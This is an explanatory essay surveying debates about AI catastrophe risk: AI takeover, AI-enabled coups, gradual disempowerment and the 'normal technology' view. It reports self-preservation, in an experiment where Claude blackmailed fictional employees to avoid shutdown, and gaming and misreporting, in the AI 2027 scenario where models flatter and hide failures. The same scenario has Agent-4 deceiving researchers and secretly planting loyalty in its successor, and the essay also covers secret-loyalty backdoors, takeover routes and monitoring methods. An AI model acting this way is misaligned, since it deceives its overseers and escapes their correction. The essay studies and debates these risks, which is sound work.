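Barak finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. In *AI 2027*, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to build and align the next. Agent-2 is mostly aligned. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile. It flatters people and sometimes hides its failures because this earned high scores in training. Agent-4's goals are to succeed at its tasks and advance AI research, and it follows its other instructions only as far as it must. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design Agent-5, Agent-4 secretly makes the new model loyal to Agent-4.

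Researchers at the company find signs that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, and someone leaks a memo about it to the press. A committee of executives and officials then has to decide whether to stop using the model, while a Chinese competitor is only a couple of months behind.

The story has two endings. In the first, the committee carries on. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government and the army, reaches an agreement with its Chinese counterpart, and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030, once robots can run the economy. In the second, the committee cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory, catches them lying, and replaces the model with one whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a small committee controls superintelligent AI.

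Barak cannot rule out the first ending, though he thinks it less likely than those who warn of it do and expects warning signs before it happens. He treats the chain of models as a continuous process and asks whether misalignment grows or shrinks as models become more capable. It would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly the same. If each generation had, for example, 1.5 times as much misalignment as the one before, the fifth successor would have nearly eight times as much as the original. With a factor of 0.7, it would have about a sixth as much. Barak is optimistic that enough investment in known methods can make misalignment shrink. Yudkowsky and Soares think no known method comes close to achieving this, and they want development to stop.

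### Christiano's estimate

Christiano used to lead alignment research at OpenAI and later worked on AI safety for the US government. He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In November he opened a series of three public lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk of AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems that pursue their own goals run the world as humans do now, and anyone who tries to stop them is as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could.

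In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview (Patel, 2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if companies went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved” in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a figure of "maybe 20 percent" from the lectures. Besides a takeover, that figure includes anyone whose normal life ends because of collateral damage from misaligned AI.

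These numbers are Christiano's judgements, and he did not present a calculation behind them, but they are consistent with each other. He thinks no single existing approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence and a one-in-two chance of losing control of it give about 17 per cent, which is consistent with his estimate of more than 10 per cent. A combination of approaches might do better than any one of them, which would lower this figure.

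In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarised the scenario Christiano has in mind. A group of agents working inside an AI company gains control of the company and copies itself onto outside machines. Billions of superhuman copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government, so the scenario depends heavily on the number of copies.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI systems had produced hundreds of new results in mathematics in about a month, and that this helped change Christiano's mind. These results are good evidence that superintelligence could come soon, but they have little bearing on whether such systems would turn on people. For that claim, Christiano relies on the argument about training and a handful of incidents.

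Wilkins thought that Christiano's seat on the board undermined his warning, since someone who believed it would be trying to shut the company down. But Gibbs (2026) reported in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano joined the board's safety committee while saying publicly that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to make the risk acceptable. People can reasonably doubt that he will change much from inside, but that doesn't affect whether his estimate is right.

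### Amodei's objection and the replies to it

In January Amodei wrote that people who think training makes a takeover inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. In a decade of working on AI systems, he has seen many neat theories about them turn out to be wrong. He thinks this argument assumes that a model pursues a single narrow goal and chooses every action to serve it. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike characters, or personas, from the text they learn from, and that later training seems mostly to bring out some of them.

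Amodei worries about personas because nobody can predict them well. A model might have read so much science fiction about rebellious machines that it expects to rebel. It might decide that humanity deserves to die for eating animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game in which the goal is to defeat everyone else. It might develop a violent or paranoid personality. He claims only that some of the strange behaviour training produces could be persistent and destructive, not that any of these stories is likely.

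If bad personas are the problem, developers can look for them and train the model to have a better character. But if seeking power is part of being good at difficult tasks, character training may only teach the model to hide its power-seeking.

Critics replied that Amodei had answered the wrong argument. They argued that power helps with most ambitious goals because of how the world works, whatever the psychology of the system pursuing them. A system that never sought an advantage might also be too weak to do the work companies want. Even if one developer built a capable system without ambition, another could build a stronger, ambitious one.

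Amodei's defenders gave the example of a programming agent. The agent might recognise that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing the software, but still just write the software, because training has shaped how it approaches code. Skilled people also work mostly from habit. The critics answered that habits don't reliably predict what wins when competition is fierce and the stakes are high.

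Much may depend on how a developer trains the model. A model that learns to predict text gets feedback on every word and mainly learns to imitate. A system that gets its reward only at the end of a long task has to work out which steps lead to that reward, which favours planning. The personas that Amodei describes come mostly from learning to predict text, so they are less reassuring the more a developer trains its agents on long tasks.

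Critics also found Amodei's use of experiments inconsistent. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Amodei dismissed the complaint that such set-ups are artificial, arguing that real training could accidentally contain similar traps. Yet he also worried that a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had recognised some of Anthropic's tests as tests. The blackmail experiment was meant to show what models might do in real companies, so it matters a good deal whether they believe the company is real.

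In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought Amodei's essay was good in many ways but saw major problems in it. One commenter on Mowshowitz's review asked how Amodei could find evidence of danger that would make China stop. In *AI 2027*, Agent-2 is mostly aligned, so there is no serious misalignment to discover until Agent-3. The hostile Agent-4 arrives about six months later, so governments that waited for proof would have about six months to act.

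### Why obedient copies might be the greater danger

The case for worrying more about people starts from how today's models fail, which Barak calls "bounded misalignment". A model may follow the letter of its instructions and ignore their purpose, or go too far and break rules to finish, but its failures relate to the task. Models generally do not pretend to do one thing while working towards an unrelated goal. The agent that posted malicious code on GitHub is an example of bounded misalignment.

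Barak thinks current models don't scheme, even though they are capable enough to. An OpenAI model recently refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry, and even a summary of its reasoning was 125 pages long, so it can carry out a long plan. He admits that scheming could still appear in more capable models and would be hard to detect. But if he is right about current models, AI systems in the next few years will mostly do what the people controlling them want.

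There is no comparable doubt that people seek power. Would-be rulers have often failed because others refused to help them. The August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, for example, collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament. Officials and engineers can also refuse to help, but they lose that ability once AI systems do their jobs.

This danger could also arrive earlier than an AI takeover, which would require AI systems to outwit everyone who tried to stop them. To run an obedient bureaucracy, they only have to read files, pick out names and send letters. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Barak argues that this requires neither the intelligence of a Nobel laureate nor any progress in robotics, since the government already has a monopoly on force.

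### Three routes to a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how AI could help a small group seize power. It describes three ways this could happen, even in an established democracy.

One way to seize power is to fill an institution with AI systems that are openly loyal to its leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with such systems. Each replacement might have a respectable reason, such as lower cost or the need to keep up with a rival country. The chain of command would look the same as before, but illegal orders would no longer have to pass through people who might disobey them. Automating an army could take years and would be visible, so a legislature would have time to insist on systems that obey the law above any commander.

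Secret loyalties would be much harder to see. A few people at an AI company could train a model to behave normally while secretly working for them. Because the model helps to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to later generations, until compromised systems were in use in the army and across the government. Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to itself in the same way in *AI 2027*, but here a person starts the process. Davidson and colleagues are most concerned about the leaders of AI companies, especially once AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed the secret loyalty.

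The remaining route is exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's. Davidson and colleagues describe a single person with millions of superintelligent systems helping them seize power. Once AI can do AI research, the leading developer might pull far ahead, and its executives or a few officials could keep the best models to themselves, citing security. The models could design weapons, break into military computers or plan a political campaign. Whoever controlled them would not need to defeat the whole army, since small forces have carried out successful coups by persuading everyone else not to intervene or preventing them from doing so.

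The routes reinforce one another. Someone with exclusive access to the best models could use them to hide secret loyalties from auditors, or to work out which parts of the government to automate first. The third route depends most on the number and speed of the copies, and on one developer being well ahead of the others. The first needs only a leader with legal authority over an automated institution.

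### Barak's obedient tax inspectors

Barak describes the danger as a "country of IRS agents in a datacenter", referring to the American tax service. He recalls that repression used to require many people. One per cent of East Germany's population informed for the Stasi, the secret police, in addition to its full-time staff. The Soviet KGB repeatedly purged its own ranks to keep them loyal. An AI workforce would be loyal to whoever trained it or wrote its instructions, and it would never leak a document or resign.

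Suppose that AI replaces the staff of the tax service, and the service's leaders order audits of their political enemies. Any one audit may be legal. The agent that carries it out works from one taxpayer's records, which don't show why someone chose that taxpayer. A human inspector who goes home and reads the news may notice that colleagues are all investigating people from the same party, but a language model, as Barak points out in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, exists only for the length of one task.

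For this reason Barak doubts that developers can prevent a seizure of power by giving AI a good character. Anthropic's written principles for Claude forbid it to help anyone seize illegitimate absolute control. Barak shares the intention but thinks such a rule cannot work, because the model won't know when it applies. Armed forces and intelligence agencies will also want systems that behave predictably, so developers will be under pressure to supply them models that refuse less.

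He also objects on principle. He believes Edward Snowden, who leaked documents about American surveillance in 2013, left civil liberties better off, but he doesn't want an AI that decides for itself when to leak classified information. He thinks it is undemocratic for a company to build one that makes such decisions. He says "we have already lost" if defending democracy depends on an AI's heroism, and that an AI should be decent in the way a good neighbour is.

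Barak wants the people who check the government to have strong AI. Legislatures and courts have adopted AI more slowly than the executive, and he wants them, the press and ordinary citizens to catch up. Some features that make AI a poor whistleblower also make it a good inspector. An agency can erase an AI inspector's memory after an inspection, so it can show the inspector more secrets than it would show a person. Officials also can't hide wrongdoing by giving the inspector too many documents to read. In the tax example, an inspector with access to all the audits could find the political pattern that no single agent can see.

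The weak point of Barak's plan is that an AI inspector can examine only what the government lets it examine, and a leader planning a coup would refuse access. Legislatures would have to establish the right of inspection in law beforehand. The plan also requires honest inspectors. Barak acknowledges that adding more copies would not help if they were misaligned and covered for one another.

Barak's employer, OpenAI, faced a version of the problem in early 2026, when it agreed to supply models to the US Department of War. The contract prohibits using the models for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of personal data bought from companies, or to direct lethal autonomous weapons. Barak welcomed these terms but thought it too early to declare victory. He said the true test would be whether OpenAI's technical safeguards and monitoring worked in classified settings, where abuse is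 hardest to detect. Until outsiders can inspect those settings, the public has to rely on what OpenAI and the department say.

People who rank loss of control first have a good reply. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that a human coup would make an AI takeover much easier. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power, and they could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were secretly misaligned, they could keep the power for themselves. A coup therefore needs either well-aligned AI or plotters who wrongly believe they have it. Plotters in a hurry could easily make that mistake, so the argument makes an AI takeover seem more likely without making a coup attempt seem less likely.

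### Restricting access or spreading it

The order matters most when the two rankings lead to opposite policies. Barak describes this as a choice between control and distribution. Governments trying to prevent loss of control or misuse might restrict the best models to a few trusted organisations and keep research secret, while governments trying to prevent a seizure of power might spread the same models widely so that nobody has a decisive advantage.

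Christiano makes a strong case for more control, at least over research. He wants companies to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. He told Patel that very unsophisticated intruders had recently broken into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, a guest recalled security staff at AI companies who assumed that Chinese intelligence had already broken in. If an adversary can steal the latest methods, a company that finds a dangerous flaw cannot safely stop, because the thief may continue.

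But Davidson and colleagues fear a few people having secret access to the best models. In the happier ending of *AI 2027*, humanity keeps control of AI, but that control rests with a small committee, and the outcome depends on how the committee uses it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent institutions and disclose more about how they use AI internally. Having more users and developers would also create more opportunities for misuse and more pressure to cut corners on safety.

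Barak mostly favours distribution. He argues that military work and training the next model are the most sensitive uses of AI, so a company that trusts its safeguards enough for those should be able to make safeguards good enough for the public. He also thinks that monitoring deters misuse better than refusals do, because a North Korean spy, for example, has little to lose from a refusal but may be put off by the risk of detection. Barak works for a company that sells access to its models and so benefits from wide access. His argument also depends on companies being able to trust their safeguards for internal use, and Christiano thinks they cannot.

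A related conflict is over whether AI should ever disobey the people in charge of it. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup. Someone who fears loss of control could object that a model that decides which orders are legitimate is harder to correct or shut down. An emergency shutdown would be difficult in any case. Gibbs reported Christiano's warning that an AI resisting a government could recruit human allies and spread confusion, until the public could not tell a rogue AI from a government or company abusing its power. Citizens who fear a coup might see a government taking control of the data centres as the start of one.

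Some measures help against both dangers. Auditors have to find a model's hidden aims whether they are looking for secret loyalties or misalignment. Better security stops spies from stealing a model and makes it harder for them to tamper with it. Even a pause doesn't have to concentrate power. Barak was pleasantly surprised that *AI 2040 Plan A*, a proposal from the group behind *AI 2027*, combines a pause with full openness about research and wide use of AI. He still worries that inspectors intrusive enough to enforce a pause could gain too much power.

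A company can also let millions of people use a model while keeping the weights on its own machines. It can then monitor users and cut off anyone dangerous. This gives courts and newspapers the AI they need and keeps the weights away from thieves, but the company can also cut off the courts and newspapers.

If a company delays a new model's release for safety tests but uses the model internally in the meantime, it has exclusive access for as long as the tests last. Anthropic waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve the next one, which avoids part of this problem because the wait restricts the company as well as the public.

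## The case that gradual and combined changes do the harm

Some people expect humans to lose influence little by little as institutions stop needing them, or several moderate crises to combine into a disaster. They think the worst outcome could come about in these ways without any person or AI system trying to take over. People who rank loss of control or seizure of power first among the risks do expect such an attempt.

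### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. They think a larger reason is that these systems cannot run without people. Companies need staff and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need people to believe them and pass them on. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed. If AI supplies the work and the thinking, the dependence ends. Deliberate control also weakens, since a strike achieves nothing if nobody needs the workers.

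In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour. The economy is therefore mostly people making things for other people. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. Once AI does that work, less money reaches workers and their wishes have less effect on what companies produce. This can happen without any company intending it, because a company that has people check every decision will lose business to a competitor that lets AI decide at once.

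Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than they are today, but a growing share of the economy serves AI operations that do not benefit them. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

States could drift in a similar way. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live on oil or similar revenue, need their citizens less and tend to give them less say. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position, and it could also automate the police and the army. Established institutions can survive such revenue, as in Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. But Norway still needs its people to work, unlike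 a fully automated state.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Harmful beliefs have always spread, but those that ruin a community tend to disappear with it. AI systems that write, recommend and talk to one another could keep an idea circulating however much it harmed people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models. The harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so Sydney shows only that AI training can preserve a cultural pattern nobody chose.

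### Why the three systems may not correct one another

Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who used to fund the government would depend on it instead, and the payments would last only as long as the government chose to serve people it no longer needed. Similarly, a government that protects its citizens from manipulative AI content gains power over what they read.

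Each system can also damage the others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from automation could do the same. Their growing wealth would buy more influence, which would help them automate more.

If this is right, making each AI system obey its owner is not enough, because all of them could follow instructions while society gradually changed for the worse. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because people gain more by getting round a limit when it sacrifices more wealth, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't.

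In a follow-up post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit argued that researchers at AI companies have little institutional reason to engage with this argument. The companies' plans concern technical dangers and may give them little leverage over the economy. He complained that Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* was detailed about biology but silent or vague on other important matters. Amodei comes closer to Kulveit's position in his 2026 essay, where he accepts that people could lose political influence when the economy stops needing their work.

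### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or irreversible decline. A decisive risk is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk is a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further event causes a collapse.

A decisive catastrophe has one source and quickly affects every part of society. An accumulative one begins with many different AI systems, each of which damages the parts of society it touches. The damage builds up and weakens society's ability to recover, so a shock that a healthier society would have survived can be fatal.

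Kasirzadeh's example takes place in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash. People riot, and disinformation has left them too divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

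In the drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, by contrast, nothing has to break down. Factories and ministries might work better than ever, but for purposes that have little to do with people.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19, an outbreak in one region that disrupted the whole world. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, which her definition requires.

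### A century of technology in ten years

Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not depend on a sudden jump in AI's abilities. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, worry about speed. They ask the reader to imagine that everything invented between 1925 and 2025 had arrived in ten years. At that pace, the United States would have dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

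If people had also thought and acted ten times faster, history would have gone the same way. But people and institutions don't speed up with technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the result to a century of ordinary technical progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations during the Cuban missile crisis, believed that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

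Their forecast depends on the growth of "AI research effort", meaning the number of human researchers it would take to do the same work as the AI systems. They estimate that each year the computing power used to train leading models grows about 4.5-fold and better algorithms make training three times as efficient. They expect this combined gain of more than tenfold to cut the computing power needed to run a model of any given ability to about a tenth. The computing power available for running models also grows 2.5-fold a year, so AI research effort grows 25-fold (10 × 2.5), while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. At those rates, AI systems doing 1/625 as much research as people would catch up in about two years.

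They estimate how much effort a century of progress requires using an economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The model gives a 600-fold increase in effort over the decade. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment.

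| | Growth in research effort per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a century of progress | 1.9-fold | 600-fold |
| Needed after allowing for experiments and equipment | 2.5-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Conservative forecast | 5-fold | 10 million-fold |
| Aggressive forecast | 25-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

The conservative forecast assumes that training runs have stopped growing and that AI systems do not speed up their own improvement. It still exceeds the higher requirement a thousandfold. The decade begins only when AI matches all human researchers, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within 20 years. The tenfold allowance for experiments is their weakest number because it is a guess. Research may speed up far less if experiments hold it back.

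If they are right, governments would have to decide within a few years how to control new weapons and automated armies, whether AI systems have rights, and who owns resources in space. AI could help with many of these decisions, but some have to be made before it is good enough to help. For example, the United States and China could agree now to share power and wealth whichever of them builds superintelligence first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent to a 20 per cent chance of everything. Once one of them has built it, that country no longer has this reason to share. Treaties also take years to negotiate, even if an AI can draft them quickly.

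### Barak's chain of smaller shocks

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak guesses that if the arrival of advanced AI goes badly, no single cause will be to blame. He calls this a "hot mess" and compares it to the First World War, which none of the participants intended to become a four-year global conflict.

His example begins with heavy job losses, for which the public blames AI, fairly or not. Public opposition slows data centre construction, so computing power runs short. AI companies reserve what they have for their most profitable customers, and inequality grows. Then a terrorist group uses AI in an attack that does serious but not catastrophic damage. The US government panics and stops the general release of new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself.

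From then on, only AI companies' own researchers and the national security agencies use the best models. Rumours spread about what these models can do, especially after one or two of them act in the outside world without permission. China stops releasing its models openly and begins a secret programme to build superintelligence. Fear of each other now drives both countries, as it drove the United States and the Soviet Union in the race for the hydrogen bomb. Eventually one side believes its AI and robots have given it a large but temporary advantage, and it is tempted to strike first.

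Misuse, misalignment and economic disruption all contribute to this outcome, though none is catastrophic by itself. Attempts to reduce risk also do some of the damage. Restricting new models after a terrorist attack is an understandable precaution, but in this scenario the resulting secrecy frightens China.

A sequence with this many steps is unlikely to happen exactly as Barak describes. His guess is about all sequences of this kind, and nobody can list them all or estimate their combined probability. He also thinks things will more likely than not go well. He wants governments to spread AI's economic gains widely, because a hot mess would be much more likely if the public bore the costs while a few people got rich.

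### Whether owners and voters would step in

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, doubts that everyone could lose power this way. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* he points out that people would still own the companies and data centres after wages disappeared. All income would go to human owners unless AI systems earned some themselves, and governments could tax AI earnings at more than 50 per cent. Perhaps dozens of people control the leading states and AI companies, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose that control. Davidson guesses that aligned AI disempowering everyone is about ten times less likely than AI causing extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe through misalignment.

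Defenders of the theory reply that ownership is worth only what the state will enforce, and that people can keep formal power after losing real control. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. This example supports the theory less than it seems to, because English kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly, and Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and beheaded him.

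Even if Davidson's objection is right, people who own no shares still lose their influence, to a few rich owners rather than to machines. He accepts that competition could concentrate power even if nobody set out to seize it, so he and Kulveit mainly disagree about whether the last few owners and rulers would lose power too.

Barak expects voters to prevent extreme inequality as long as the United States remains a democracy. Dislike of AI unites supporters of both main parties, and he thinks widespread economic pain would force the government to act. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that both Kulveit and Kasirzadeh treat people as onlookers and include only feedback that makes matters worse. His examples of people resisting are the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers who destroyed threshing machines in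 the 1830s. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects countries with different laws and institutions to develop differently, which makes a uniform global drift less likely.

But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects resistance to AI to cause serious social conflict, which sounds more like one of Barak's shocks than a smooth correction.

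Kulveit and colleagues' main reply is that people's leverage may shrink before they have much reason to use it. Protests and strikes work because governments and companies need people's cooperation. By the time the harm is obvious, governments and companies may need that cooperation much less, and an AI-equipped police force might stop unrest before it grows.

Davidson thinks a gradual problem leaves time to understand it and respond, with better AI to help. Barak gives some reason to doubt this. He notes that governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and he fears that AI may be like climate change, gradual and politically contested.

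### Looking for signs of drift

The theory is hard to test because it allows for years of prosperity before the harm appears. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people might not notice small losses of control until they have already given up their authority, and calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they have no realistic way to regain it. Researchers could try to measure the first condition today, but the second is a prediction.

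Kulveit and colleagues propose several things to track:

- In the economy, AI's share of GDP as a category separate from labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the amount AI systems spend without supervision.
- In culture, how much widely read or watched material comes from people rather than AI, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become.
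- In politics, how complex laws are, how much AI does in courts and security services, and whether voting and other democratic methods still change what governments do.

Kasirzadeh wants separate bodies to monitor different parts of society and share their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not specify the danger thresholds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI having automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise each advance might seem too small to act on.

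*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people use language models. Taking an AI's advice counts only when it has effects such as leaving someone with a distorted view of reality or with value judgements that are not authentically their own. Teams of people and AI with this problem might still outcompete people working alone, which would connect individual habits to the larger drift toward disempowerment. But such research cannot show whether governments and companies still respond to the public.

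A fall in labour's share of GDP would not show that the theory is right either, since people who reject it also expect AI to replace a great deal of work. The theory's more distinctive prediction is that governments will respond less to their citizens as they depend less on them. If AI produced a large share of GDP and voters could still get their governments to tax that output and spend the money on them, that would count against Kulveit and colleagues' theory.

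## The case that the scenario misdescribes AI

Amodei, Christiano, Davidson and Kulveit disagree about how AI might harm people, but all take seriously the possibility that it could do most of the work people do now. Sceptics question that possibility for independent reasons that are easy to confuse. Some expect AI to spread through the economy about as slowly as electricity did. Others think that models trained to give expected answers will not produce new questions, or that even a very intelligent machine would have little power over the physical world and politics. The events of 2026 have affected these views differently.

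### Why capable AI might spread slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, that change will be slow. They expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and later stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

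"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes methods, applications and adoption. A method is a general technique, such as the large language model. An application is a product that uses it, such as a tool for drafting contracts. Adoption happens when people change how they work to take advantage of the product. Methods can improve very quickly without applications and adoption keeping up.

AI applications take time to develop wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero played chess against itself and within a few hours was better than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data, but this took over two decades because developers couldn't let the cars learn by crashing. Products can also fail in ways that their makers' tests miss. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to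 predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It partly relied on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

Adoption can be slower still. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little to raise measured productivity. Factories gained much from it only after their owners rearranged them around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same lag in AI. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

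Even a country of geniuses would have to learn much of what an organisation knows on the job, perhaps separately in each organisation, because it is not written down. Companies and hospitals might also refuse to share their data.

### Control without a person approving every step

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become meaningfully more capable than people using AI. If they are right, controlling AI is much easier than the usual picture of a superintelligence locked in a box suggests.

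Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to have to approve every action an AI system takes. They largely agree with Kulveit and colleagues, who argue that a company working this way will lose business to faster rivals, and they add that the person may end up approving actions without really checking them. They prefer methods that other industries already use. Auditors can examine a system before and during use, and monitors can call in a person when something looks wrong. Automatic circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a safety threshold, as they halt trading on stock exchanges. Under the security rule of "least privilege", an agent gets access only to what its task requires. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying what AI should do and checking that it does.

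They also think companies will usually want this control, because badly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be profitable. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and now leads the industry. Cruise took more risks, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit. They admit that social media has been different. A crash is easy to blame on a carmaker, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so social media companies have faced fewer consequences for neglecting safety.

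### Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment

Given this account of control, Narayanan and Kapoor would make the companies that build and use AI responsible for preventing accidents, and would add regulation where the market gives those companies too little reason to be careful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see arms races as an old problem. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, and stopped when regulators made them bear the cost. Countries have less reason to race like this, since the country that allows unsafe AI suffers most of the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this with nuclear power, which never produced an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. But they leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large omission for anyone using their essay to answer Amodei, whose AI geniuses might run a drone army, or *AI 2027*,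 in which a committee keeps using a dangerous model because of competition with China.

On misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model cannot reliably recognise harmful requests because it lacks the context. Someone who asks for a persuasive email may want to sell shoes or steal passwords. Barak makes the same point about his AI tax inspectors. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore put most defences where an attack arrives. Email filters and secure browsers can stop a fraudulent message whoever wrote it, and suppliers can screen orders for materials that someone might use to make a biological weapon. They think AI will help defenders, for example by finding software flaws before attackers do.

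"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. Its example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or going to miss, and further measurements settled which. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

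Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary caution would catch most misaligned systems. Suppose a company asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and the robot steals them. The company would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a system with hidden aims would pay for the paperclips until it was powerful enough to get away with stealing them. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an important engineering problem. Developers can inspect a model's inner workings and use other AI systems to look for lies. Much depends on whether AI systems get better at hiding their aims faster than people using AI get better at detecting them. Comparisons with earlier technologies offer little help here, because those technologies could not try to deceive their inspectors.

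If AI is a normal technology, the harms to worry about most are inequality, job losses in particular occupations, mass surveillance and damage to democracy and the press. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these to come from people and organisations using AI to pursue their own interests. They consider these harms extremely serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

### Why they prefer resilience to restricting access

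Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting powerful AI to a few organisations, which they call nonproliferation, would fail. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost of training keeps falling, so the restrictions would have to become harsher every year. The policy makes sense to someone who fears a superintelligence, since governments could watch a handful of developers closely.

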